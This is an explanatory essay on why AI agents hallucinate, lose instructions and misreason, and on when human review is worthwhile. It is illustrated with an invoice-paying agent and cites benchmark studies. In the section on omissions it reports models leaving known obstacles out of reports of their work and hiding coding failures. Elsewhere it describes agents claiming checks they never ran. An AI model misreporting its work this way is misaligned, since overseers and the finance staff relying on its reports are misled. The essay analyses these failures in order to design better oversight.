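# Hallucination, Limited Context and Reasoning Gaps in AI Agents, and the Case for Human Verification

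## What an agent is, and the argument for human review

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task step by step, using the result of each action to choose the next. Companies use agents to pay invoices, answer customers and change software. Some mistakes recur. Agents assert things that nothing supports, stop following an instruction from earlier in the task, or draw the wrong conclusion from correct records. These mistakes can do more harm in an agent than in a chatbot that only answers questions, because the agent may act on them, for example by sending a payment, before anyone checks.

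The usual remedy is to have a person check the agent's work before it takes effect. How well this works depends partly on the agents and partly on the reviewers, who have to notice the errors.

### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text, having learned from a very large body of writing which text tends to come next. It handles text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and produces its output one token at a time. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once. Input and output share that space, so a long input leaves less room for the answer.

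A model alone cannot open an email. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary from a company that hosts AI models, describes the bare model as having no memory between calls and no loop: it answers one prompt and stops. The harness, the software around the model, supplies what is missing. It gathers the text the model will read, offers it a set of tools and carries out the actions it requests. Those requests are tool calls. In a tool call the model writes the name of a function and fills in the inputs, for example a purchase-order search with the number 7731. The model only writes the request; the harness runs the search. (Usage of these words varies. Some engineers reserve "scaffold" for the instructions and tool descriptions, while the makers of coding agents tend to call everything except the model the harness.)

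The programmer Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, defines an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, the OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026) describes how this loop works in Codex, the company's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, the list of tools and the user's request. The model then produces either a tool call or a final message. If it produces a tool call, the harness executes it, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. The loop repeats until the model produces a message with no tool call, and control then returns to the user.

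At each step the model rereads the task's record, which is its only memory of the task unless the harness gives it a separate place to keep notes. The record grows with each step. If the opening prompt takes 5,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000, the model reads 16,000 tokens on the twelfth step. After sixty twelve-step tasks in one session, the record would exceed 700,000 tokens. Codex handles this growth with compaction, in which the harness replaces the record with a shorter version once it exceeds a set length. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* warns that overly aggressive compaction can drop details whose importance only becomes clear later.

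Engineers call the full record of an agent's steps, tool calls and results on one task the trajectory. This record may not match the actual outcome. In an example from Anthropic's testing guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a flight-booking agent ends by reporting a successful booking, but the booking succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database.

Plenty of business software uses a language model without being an agent in this sense. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which programmers set the path in advance and the model fills in particular steps, from agents, which direct their own path. Most business deployments combine fixed rules with some freedom for the model, according to the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

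### An agent that pays invoices

Take a company that orders forty office chairs at $120 each. It issues purchase order 7731 for $4,800, the chairs arrive, and the supplier emails an invoice. An agent in the accounts department then works through about twelve steps:

1. Open the next unread email in the supplier inbox.
2. Extract the supplier's name, invoice number, amount, order number and bank account from the attached invoice.
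3. Find the supplier in the company's vendor list.
4. Compare the bank account on the invoice with the one on file.
5. Fetch purchase order 7731.
6. Compare quantities and prices line by line.
7. Fetch the warehouse's receipt and confirm that the chairs arrived.
8. Search past invoices for a duplicate.
9. Read the payment terms and work out the due date.
10. Enter the invoice in the accounts under the right category.
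11. Schedule the payment.
12. Send the finance team a note saying what it did.

Most of these steps involve only reading or comparing. Step 10 changes the company's own books, which an accountant can correct. Step 11 leads to money leaving the company, and getting it back then depends on whoever received it.

A fixed program could handle the standard cases, but the agent is more useful when a supplier bundles three orders into one invoice or puts the order number only in the body of the email.

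Real products come close to this. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes an agent in the company's Business Central accounting software that monitors an inbox for PDF invoices, identifies the vendor, suggests an account for each line and drafts a purchase invoice. Dynamics Communities' *Purchase Order Matching with the Business Central Payables Agent* reports that version 27.3 of Business Central added matching against purchase orders. Unlike the agent in the chair example, Microsoft's agent produces only drafts. A person must approve a draft before it becomes a purchase invoice, and must also approve any new vendor record. Microsoft tells customers to always review the agent's vendor matches and account suggestions because they can be wrong.

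In the chair example, the three failures would look like this:

- A hallucination is a statement or action that the agent presents as well founded although neither the facts nor its own records support it: at step 7 the search for a warehouse receipt comes back empty, and the agent writes that all forty chairs arrived.
- A lost instruction is one that the agent received and no longer follows: the finance manager wrote that morning that payments to suppliers with new bank details must wait for her, a compaction dropped the sentence, and on the fortieth invoice the agent schedules such a payment.
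- A reasoning gap is a wrong inference, plan or choice made with the needed information in view: at step 8 the search turns up a paid invoice for the same order and the same $4,800, and the agent treats the new one as a separate purchase because its number ends in a different letter.

Whichever of these happens, the finance team may receive the same note at step 12: invoice checked, payment scheduled.

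### Where the person comes in

People use "human oversight" for arrangements that differ mainly in timing. With a human in the loop, the $4,800 payment waits in a queue until an accountant approves it. With a human on the loop, the agent schedules the payment itself while an accountant watches and can cancel it. In a later audit, the accountant goes through last month's payments, finds the mistakes and tries to recover the money. An audit can lead to a better agent, but it comes too late to stop the payments it reviews.

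Military writing uses the same vocabulary. *Principles into Practice* contrasts a pilot who explicitly authorises each stage of an engagement with a supervisor who monitors a system and can override it but does not directly control it in real time.

IMDA lists four levels of human involvement. At the first and strictest, a person reviews and approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment. At the third, it needs approval only at critical steps or failures, and IMDA's example is a payment above a set amount. At the fourth, it needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards. If the set amount were $10,000, a $4,800 payment would need approval at the second level but not at the third.

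Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 primer from the research institute Data & Society, add a form of control that comes before the agent starts. Steering, as they call it, means limiting which files and services the agent can reach, setting budgets, and revising its plan. For the invoice agent, that could mean blocking it from creating vendors and limiting how much it can pay out each day.

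The agent can also ask the person for input. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes Claude filing receipts from a business trip. When the expense system flags a hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap, Claude doesn't know the cap, so it asks whether to fetch the expense policy before trying again. An accountant would welcome the same behaviour at step 7, when the warehouse receipt is missing, but it helps only if the agent notices that something is missing.

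In practice people move between these arrangements. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without manual approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was above 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns (a turn being the agent's work between one user message and its reply) compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in. That is a reasonable interpretation, but these users are mostly programmers, who can often run the code to see whether it works, while an accounts clerk has no equivalent test for a payment.

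### The argument in five premises

The case for making an agent wait runs as follows:

1. Agents err at a rate that matters.
2. Their errors can pass unnoticed into later steps.
3. Some of these errors are costly or cannot be undone.
4. Automatic checks leave some of them uncaught.
5. People catch enough of the remainder at an acceptable cost.

Therefore some actions should wait for a person.

Whether an error rate is acceptable depends on volume. An agent that gets one payment in a hundred wrong will make a hundred wrong payments a year if it handles 10,000 invoices. *New Paper: Towards a science of AI agent reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, reports that financial errors such as incorrect charges remained a common failure in tests of agents built on 14 models.

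The second premise follows from the loop. Once the agent has wrongly written that the chairs arrived, that sentence stays in the record, and the model reads it at every later step along with the true ones. Nothing in the loop itself marks it as doubtful. If each error became apparent at the next step, the agent or a simple rule could often correct it then, and a person would have less to do.

The third premise is what justifies waiting. If every mistake were cheap to reverse, an audit at the end of the month would do.

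Passi and Singh illustrate the fourth with a case from a computational biology laboratory. Researchers there asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have computed an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the test's tolerance and passed the automatic check. The team found the problem only when they went through the agent's steps.

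The fifth premise combines a claim about people with a claim about money, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose automatic checks stop half of the invoice agent's errors, so that one payment in 200 is still wrong when it reaches the reviewer. If a wrong payment loses $4,800 and the reviewer catches half of the wrong ones, each review saves an average of 1/200 × 1/2 × $4,800, or $12. A review is then worth doing if it costs $5 in staff time, but not if it costs $20. The catch rate, the share of real errors that a check detects, matters as much as the size of the loss. If the reviewer catches only one wrong payment in ten, the average saving falls to $2.40 and even the $5 review loses money.

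Two parts of this argument are in dispute. The first is which actions "some" should cover. Microsoft makes every invoice draft wait for review. IMDA considers continuous oversight of everything impractical at scale, and wants checkpoints for high-stakes or irreversible actions, where work stops until a check has cleared it. Anthropic argues that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters, without approving every action. Its data suggests that a narrow scope would leave few actions to review, since only 0.8% of nearly a million tool calls sampled from its customers' agents appeared irreversible. However, Claude itself classified the calls, and nearly half of them came from software engineering, where undoing things is comparatively easy. In the invoice example, one step in twelve (about 8%) sends money out.

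The other dispute is over whether people catch enough errors. IMDA says automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output and overlook evidence against it, is a growing concern as agents get more capable. Anthropic reports that users sometimes tune out repeated approval prompts, and now offers a mode in which they approve a whole plan at the start. Passi and Singh hold that human oversight will always be necessary, but that a human overseer can do little without knowledge of the system, a clear view of what it did and real control over it.

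Responsibility is a separate reason for wanting a person there. Willison argues that a human, unlike software, can be held accountable for a decision. That may be right, but it does not support the fifth premise, because an accountant who approves every payment without reading it is still accountable for all of them. Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zones" for people in that position, who take the blame for failures they had little chance of preventing.

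## Hallucination in answers and in actions

Only a claim that an agent presents as well founded can be a hallucination. An agent that writes "I found no warehouse receipt, but the chairs have probably arrived" has not hallucinated, because it labels its guess as a guess. Fiction that a user asked for is also excluded. The definition further requires that the claim fail two tests, one against the facts and one against the agent's own records.

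Researchers often treat failures on the two tests as two kinds of hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, describe the usual division between extrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the training data or external reality, and intrinsic ones, which contradict the user's prompt. To illustrate the extrinsic kind, they asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts. To illustrate the intrinsic kind, they asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK. The prompt contains the word, which has one D, but the model answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in the survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, use the terms "factuality" and "faithfulness" for much the same division.

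An agent depends on records far more than a chatbot does. An invoice agent, for example, cannot know from its training data whether forty chairs reached a particular warehouse last Tuesday. It has to get that from the receipt, so most of its possible hallucinations are claims that its tool results don't support.

### Hallucinated actions

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea of hallucination from what a model writes to what an agent does. It defines an action as a hallucination if the action is unfaithful to the task instructions, the history of steps so far, or the current observation, meaning the latest screen, file or tool result. An invoice agent would be unfaithful to its instructions if it promised a supplier early payment when its task was only to enter the invoice. It would be unfaithful to the history if it entered an invoice that the record shows it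 has already entered, and to the observation if it clicked an "Approve" button that isn't on the screen.

Some hallucinations occur in an otherwise ordinary tool call. Suppose an invoice gives no order number, the purchase-order search requires one, and the model makes up 7713. The request is well formed, so the harness runs it, and if order 7713 exists, the agent gets the details of somebody else's purchase. Hallucinations can also appear in answers. A customer-service agent that finds no rule on opened goods may write that the company refunds them within 60 days, and the customer cannot tell that sentence from a real policy. The agent can also hallucinate in its final report, as when it writes in the note at step 12 that it compared the bank accounts, but the trajectory contains no lookup of the vendor list.

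In one case that Zhang and colleagues collected, an agent has to message several employees about their passwords. After writing to Mike Chen, it tries to open the chat with Mark Johnson, but its click is malformed and the screen stays on Mike's chat. The agent carries on as if the switch had worked and sends Mark's password to Mike. In another case, an agent is asking a colleague to approve the deletion of some code repositories when a question comes up that its task did not cover. It answers "1-2 weeks", an estimate based on nothing it has read.

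Zhang and colleagues treat hallucinated actions as a subset of wrong actions. They don't count it as hallucination when an agent presses the wrong button because it doesn't know the software, plans badly, or loses earlier steps because its context window is too small. The payment to new bank details in the chair example is an error of the last kind, because once compaction has dropped the finance manager's sentence, the payment is faithful to everything the model can still read.

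Lin and colleagues define hallucination much more broadly. They sort agent hallucinations into five types (reasoning, execution, perception, memorization and communication) with eighteen causes, and include plans that look plausible but are logically flawed. By that definition, treating a duplicate invoice as a new purchase is also a hallucination. The narrower definition is more useful for choosing checks. Comparing the agent's claims with its records exposes an invented receipt but not the duplicate, because the agent may have quoted both invoices correctly.

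To measure hallucinated actions, Zhang and colleagues ran agents in six existing test environments, among them a simulated company and a set of websites. They looked for steps at which the agent had enough information to act correctly but something in the situation invited a hallucination. They froze the agent's record at each such step, used a model to write variations, and asked each model under test for the next action. OpenAI's model o4-mini then graded the action as faithful, incomplete or hallucinated. (An incomplete action might be to go on searching for a missing field without ever reporting that it is missing.)

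Across thirteen models from 2024 and 2025, between 26% and 44% of the actions were hallucinations. The rate depended heavily on the situation. GPT-4o, for example, hallucinated 59% of the time when a user wanted something that the environment made impossible, but never when a pop-up interrupted the task.

Every test begins at a risky moment, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary work. The grader, o4-mini, is also imperfect and agreed with human labels on about 76% of a sample of 160 cases. The models tested are well behind those of late 2026. The benchmark is therefore better evidence of which situations cause errors than of how often errors occur.

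### Outdated records and lucky guesses

Suppose a supplier renegotiated its payment terms from 30 days to 14 in March, but nobody updated the vendor list. The agent writes that payment is due in 30 days. That is false, but the agent's record supports it, so it isn't a hallucination under the two-test definition or Zhang and colleagues' criterion. Kalai and colleagues would count it as an error, because their definition depends on whether the statement is true. The distinction helps a company choose the right remedy, which here is to correct the vendor list, since a better model would write the same wrong terms.

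In the reverse case, the agent guesses and happens to be right. At step 7 the search for a receipt comes back empty, but the agent writes that all forty chairs arrived. They did arrive, and the warehouse was a day late with its paperwork. The statement is true, so under the literal definition it is not a hallucination, and Kalai and colleagues would call it valid. Zhang and colleagues would call it a hallucination, because the agent ignored what it had just observed. Their criterion is the better guide to risk here. The same behaviour will produce a false statement the next time a delivery is missing, and a test that checks only outcomes will pass the agent until then. If the note adds that the agent "confirmed delivery against the receipt", the case is no longer ambiguous, because no receipt existed and the claim is false.

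### Why models produce plausible falsehoods

Kalai and colleagues, three of them at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, offer a two-part mathematical explanation of hallucination. The first part concerns pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. They prove that a model trained this way should be expected to produce certain kinds of falsehood even if every sentence in the training text is true.

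The proof turns writing into a yes-or-no problem. Divide all plausible statements into a valid set V and an error set E. Make a mixture, half of it statements from the (true) training text and half of it random picks from E, and ask of each statement whether it is valid. A language model can act as the judge, because it assigns a probability to every statement. The rule is to accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The share of the mixture that this judge gets wrong is the misclassification rate. The theorem ties it to the share of falsehoods in the model's own output:

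error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is tiny when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The term δ is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training text that does. It measures calibration, which is how well a model's probabilities match what actually occurs.

The judge can make two kinds of error, and each corresponds to false statements in the model's output. If the judge accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/|E| and will sometimes write it. Now suppose the judge rejects true statements that make up 10% of the training text. A well-calibrated model then puts about 10% of its output below the threshold. Each true statement below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so true statements can fill very little of that 10%, and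 falsehoods fill the rest. The factor of 2 comes from the mixture, where true and false statements each make up only half.

An unknown birthday illustrates the bound. If the model has no information about a person and always gives a date, each of the 365 dates gets a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364. The judge therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and misclassifies the true half of the mixture, a rate of 1/2. Since δ is zero here, the bound is 2 × 1/2 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is also how often a random date is wrong.

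A model could avoid all errors by answering "I don't know" to everything, but its δ would be large because its output would no longer resemble the training text. Pretraining pushes δ down because a model with a large δ could improve its training score just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

Birthdays, invoice numbers and bank accounts follow no pattern, so a model can know only those it has seen. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many it hasn't seen with a method of Alan Turing's, which uses the share of observations in a sample that occur exactly once to estimate the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, they expect a base model (one that has had only pretraining) to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts. The errors come mainly from facts the model never saw, and the facts seen once are used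 only to estimate how common those are. The full theorem also subtracts corrections, which total about two percentage points when the training data contains 100 million birthday statements. That leaves a minimum of 18%, less δ.

A company's purchase orders are an extreme case, since the training text will contain almost none of them. A model that answers a question about order 7731 without looking it up is guessing.

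Kalai and colleagues name other causes besides rare facts. Training text contains falsehoods, and models repeat them. Some questions are unlike anything in the training text, and others, such as a request to decipher a well-encrypted message, need more computation than any ordinary computer could perform.

### How grading rewards guessing

The second part of the explanation concerns post-training, the later stage in which developers shape a model's behaviour, often to reduce hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers grade models works against that aim. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while declining to answer earns zero. Guessing never scores worse than declining, however unsure the model is.

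They looked at ten popular tests and found that nine grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit on a ten-point scale, but may still score "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains hallucinations. One of the nine is SWE-bench, in which a model repairs faults in real software and automatic tests check the result. A coding agent that admits it couldn't find the fault gets the same score there as one that submits a useless repair.

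Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. The first abstains on the remaining 40, while the second guesses on all of them and gets 10 right. The second model has higher accuracy, 70% compared with 60%, even though it gave 30 false answers and the first gave none.

Kalai and colleagues propose putting a confidence threshold, t, into the instructions for each question. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can then expect

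p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

points from answering, and this is above zero only when p is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 0.5 and 9 points for t = 0.9. For t = 0.75 it is 3 points (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3). At that threshold the guesser's score drops to 70 − 30 × 3, or −20, and the cautious model keeps its 60.

They want this rule added to existing tests, because they think another specialised hallucination test would have little effect beside all the tests that reward guessing.

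The same arithmetic applies to payments. If paying a correct invoice without review saves $5 of staff time and a wrong payment loses $4,800, the penalty is 960 times the reward, and the agent should act alone only when it is more than 99.9% sure. Kalai and colleagues consider penalties based on real harms impractical for general tests, because the harms differ between applications. A company that knows its own costs can set such a penalty, but it needs an agent that is right 999 times in 1,000 when it is 99.9% sure.

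### Objections

Hallucination is not inevitable, even if pretraining leads to errors. Several writers have concluded that it is, but Kalai and colleagues give a trivial counterexample: a system with a fixed list of questions and answers plus a calculator, which responds "I don't know" to anything else. It never hallucinates, but it would be of little use in an accounts department. Other theoretical work that they cite finds a trade-off. For broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data will either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

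A more damaging objection is that agents don't run on base models. Post-training changes a model's probabilities, and Kalai and colleagues reprint charts in which GPT-4 is well calibrated before reinforcement learning (training by reward) and less so afterwards. For a model with a large δ, the lower bound may guarantee very little. The case that today's models hallucinate for the reasons given therefore rests mostly on the argument about grading. The evidence for that argument is thinner, consisting of a short proof about the best strategy under accuracy grading and the survey of ten tests. Kalai and colleagues did not train models under the two grading rules and compare them, which would test the argument more directly.

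The account also fits some agent failures better than others. When an agent reports a step it never took, its own record contradicts the report, so the problem isn't a rare fact missing from its training text. Grading could still be to blame if tests reward claims of success. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that tuning models on open-ended conversation encourages speculative answers, and that the models then behave the same way in settings where a button either exists or doesn't. They call this explanation likely but don't test it.

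Kalai and colleagues concede that "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" are crude categories. A wrong account number is worse than a misspelled street, but both count as "wrong". An agent can also search again or ask the accountant instead of answering or giving up. The case for rewarding honest uncertainty still holds, but a test for agents would have to reward good questions as well as plain refusals.

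### What search and reasoning leave unsolved

An agent that can search the company's records doesn't have to remember them. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucination, but they add that accuracy grading still rewards guessing when a search fails to produce a confident answer. The agent faced this situation at step 7, when its receipt search came back empty. An answer based on a search is also only as accurate as the record behind it, as with the outdated payment terms.

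Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, remove other errors, including some that a search engine would not help with. DeepSeek-R1 counts the Ds in DEEPSEEK correctly by spelling the word out. A model that answers at once has difficulty partly because it reads the word as a few tokens, such as D, EEP, SEE and K, instead of as letters.

Zhang and colleagues tested a chat model and a reasoning model from DeepSeek. With ambiguous or misleading instructions, the chat model hallucinated in 42% of cases and the reasoning model in 5%. When the record contained earlier mistakes that the environment had flagged, the rates were 34% and 7%. But on questions outside the scope of the agent's task, the reasoning model did worse, hallucinating in 43% of cases against the chat model's 27%. Neither model completed every case, because some records were too long for the set-up,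 so the exact gaps deserve little weight. Still, the pattern gives reason to doubt that a reasoning model will more readily say when it lacks an answer.

### Rates for current models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's September 2026 launch announcement, reports a rate of 4.2% on an internal hallucination benchmark, compared with 12.2% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misdescribe its own capabilities in one evaluation. The benchmark rates differ by about the same factor, so the benchmark probably measures false claims about what the model can do, such as claiming to have sent an email when it has no email tool. A low rate of such claims is welcome in an agent, but it is little evidence of whether the agent will invent a warehouse receipt.

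The figure also changed between archived copies of the announcement, which Forlini (2026) compared for the magazine *Fortune* in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*. Astra's rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%, while Sol's went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version of the model and the test set-up. A few points is nearly as large as the 4.2% rate itself. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that OpenAI's technical documentation gives barely any details of the test, not even the number of questions. If there were 500 questions, a change from 4.2% to 2% would mean a drop from 21 failures to 10.

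OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter on hallucinations, which reports tests of the model on cases that users had flagged. These cases resemble real use, but they leave out hallucinations that no user noticed.

A much higher number comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The news site Aigazine reports a hallucination rate close to 89% for GPT-5.4, an older OpenAI model. This rate measures how often a model that doesn't have the right answer gives a wrong one instead of declining. At this rate, a model that got half of a hundred questions right would give about 44 wrong answers and decline about six times, which is close to the behaviour that accuracy grading rewards.

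| Source | What counts as a hallucination | Share of what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, internal benchmark | Probably a false claim about the model's own abilities | An undisclosed number of test cases | 4.2% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Zhang and colleagues | An action unfaithful to instructions, history or observation | Risky moments in agent tasks | 26–44% (models of 2024–2025) |
| Aigazine, on AA-Omniscience | A wrong answer where the model could have declined | Questions not answered correctly | About 89% (GPT-5.4) |

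These rows differ in what they count and in the age of the models, so they shouldn't be read as a trend. None of them shows how often an agent with access to the records reports something the records don't support, which is the number the finance team needs.

OpenAI's announcement suggests that grading has changed little. Its tables list Astra's scores on GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, two sets of very hard questions. Kalai and colleagues name GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam among the tests that give no credit for "I don't know". The tables don't show how often Astra declines to answer. OpenAI does describe a change in behaviour that an accountant would want at step 7. When an instruction leaves something open, Astra asks a focused question if the answer could change the result, and on important decisions it waits for a reply.

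If the drop from 12.2% to 4.2% is real, it also counts somewhat against Kalai and colleagues, because OpenAI achieved it while the popular tests still rewarded guesses. Targeted training may be able to remove particular kinds of hallucination without any reform of the leaderboards, though one narrow benchmark isn't enough to show this. After GPT-6.2 Astra replaced GPT-6 Astra in November, developers who tried the new models complained that hallucination had increased, according to *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园. These complaints are hands-on impressions, which are weaker evidence than a repeat of the same test would be.

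### Reports that leave something out

The clearest finding about the GPT-6.2 models concerns omissions in their reports of their own work. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, relays the company's summary that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". Because the obstacles were known, the omissions are failures of reporting and cannot be explained by poor searching.

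The size of the change is harder to determine. *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) cites a news report that OpenAI's tests found Astra twice as likely to hide coding failures, but notes that the headline omits what Astra was compared with. A doubling from 1% to 2% would matter much less to a customer than one from 20% to 40%.

In the chair example, the agent would find no warehouse receipt, schedule the payment anyway and send this note: "Invoice matched to purchase order 7731. Payment scheduled." Both sentences are true. The note contains no hallucination under the two-test definition, but the finance team will take it to mean that the chairs arrived.

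It seems cleaner to treat omission as a separate failure from hallucination, though it can do the same damage. A definition of hallucination that covered what a note implies would include this one, which implies that every check went well when neither the facts nor the records support that. But what a note implies depends on what its readers expect, and two auditors could easily disagree about it. OpenAI doesn't classify omission as hallucination either. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception".

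The distinction affects which checks will work. Software that compares each sentence of the note with the agent's records will pass the note, because every sentence matches. To catch the gap, somebody has to decide in advance what the note must cover. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions. A company could go further and give the invoice agent a form with a required field for the warehouse receipt number. With no receipt on file, the agent would have to leave the field blank, which anyone can see, or make up a number, which a search of the warehouse records would expose.

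## What a limited context window does to a long task

In the last example, the agent's record included the failed search for a receipt, and only the note omitted it. On a long task, problems can start earlier, when the model can't read the whole record or makes poor use of what it reads.

The context window imposes a hard limit, and the model has no access to text that doesn't fit. There is also an effective limit, beyond which the text fits but the model uses it badly. Researchers call this loss of accuracy as the input grows "context rot". According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), quality often becomes unacceptable before the window is full. A bigger window raises the hard limit but may not raise the effective one.

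### How a model uses earlier text

A model interprets each token using the tokens before it, through a mechanism called attention. For the current token, the model computes a list of numbers describing what information would be relevant. For each earlier token, it has another list describing what that token offers. The model compares the lists to score each earlier token, converts the scores into shares that add up to one, and blends the content of the earlier tokens in proportion to their shares. Large models do this in many parallel units, called heads, and repeat it through many layers.

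Long inputs take a lot of computation because the model compares each token with every token before it. An input of 1,000 tokens takes about 500,000 comparisons per attention head, and one of 10,000 tokens takes about 50 million.

The conversion into shares also makes tokens compete. If the relevant token has the score s* and the others have scores s₁, s₂ and so on, its share is

a* = e^(s*) / (e^(s*) + e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + …)

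Suppose the model needs a supplier's bank account. The token that holds it scores 14, and 30,000 unrelated tokens score 0 each. The account still gets 98% of the attention, because each unrelated token adds so little to the sum. If an old email gives a different account for the same supplier, and the token for that account also scores 14, the right account's share drops to 49%.

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) showed that models overlook information in the middle of a long input, and in 2025 the database company Chroma found that accuracy fell across 18 models as inputs got longer. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, points out that such studies varied length and content together, and tries to separate their effects.

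Each of Liu's test inputs contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended by asking for the code. The rest of the input was either neutral filler (random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence) or more statements of the same form, some of which gave the river a different code. With 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, one small model found the code at least 96% of the time. With statements of the same form instead, its accuracy was between 11% and 21% at 8,000 to 32,000 tokens.

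Most of the errors came from statements that directly contradicted the right one. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models Liu tested were right 97–100% of the time when no other statement mentioned the river's code, and 25–52% of the time when at least one did. Codes for other things made hardly any difference. The share of attention on the right statement explained 35–58% of the variation in the models' performance, while length explained 2–8%.

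Liu measured attention without manipulating it, so the causal link is unproven, and the models have at most 3 billion parameters, far fewer than the ones behind commercial agents. Length alone can also do harm, since padding the questions of a general-knowledge exam with blank space to 4,096 tokens cut one model's score from 59% to 36%. Still, Liu's result suggests that in an accounts department, two bank accounts for one supplier would interfere with each other more than forty invoices from forty suppliers.

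### A day of invoices in tokens

Suppose the invoice agent handles sixty invoices in one session. The sizes below are invented but plausible.

| Item | Tokens per invoice | Tokens per day |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and tool descriptions | One copy for the session | 5,000 |
| Supplier's email | 1,000 | 60,000 |
| Text of the attached invoice | 2,500 | 150,000 |
| Vendor record and payment terms | 1,000 | 60,000 |
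| Purchase order and warehouse receipt | 2,500 | 150,000 |
| Past invoices from the duplicate search | 3,000 | 180,000 |
| Agent's reasoning, tool calls and final note | 2,000 | 120,000 |
| Total | 12,000 | 725,000 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a window of one million tokens, so the day's work fits. It would no longer fit if sixteen suppliers each attached a thirty-page contract at 600 tokens a page, which would add 288,000 tokens. Harnesses also tend to compact the context before the window is full. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual trigger at 90–95% of the window. With a 400,000-token window and a 95% trigger, this agent would reach compaction during its 32nd invoice.

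The bill grows faster than the record, because the harness sends the whole record back to the model at every step. Over 720 steps the model would read about 262 million tokens. At OpenAI's standard price for Astra, $10 per million input tokens, that comes to roughly $2,600, or $44 an invoice. Sixty separate sessions would need only 7.6 million tokens and cost about $76. (OpenAI charges a separate rate for text it has cached from an earlier call, so the real gap would be smaller.)

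A fresh session for each invoice is therefore the obvious design, and probably the right one for routine work, but it doesn't solve the memory problem. If the finance manager gives the agent an instruction at nine in the morning, later sessions won't contain it unless someone adds it to their opening prompts.

### How agents do as the record grows

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) took fifteen office-style tasks and kept the instructions the same while enlarging the simulated workplace. In one task, the agent collects exam details from a course website and emails, then enters them in a spreadsheet. The researchers could vary the relevant data from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens by adding courses, announcements and irrelevant messages. Each model made 75 attempts at each length, and a script checked the final state of the workplace.

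Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 96% of attempts at 8,000 tokens, 84% at 32,000, 34% at 128,000 and 15% at 256,000. The last figure is low partly because the model's window held only 200,000 tokens and the harness cut off the oldest text. Gemini 3 Flash's window held over a million tokens, so this limit doesn't explain why its success rate fell from 64% to 17%. At the 128,000-token setting, it succeeded 21% of the time, even though its average run filled only about a tenth of the window.

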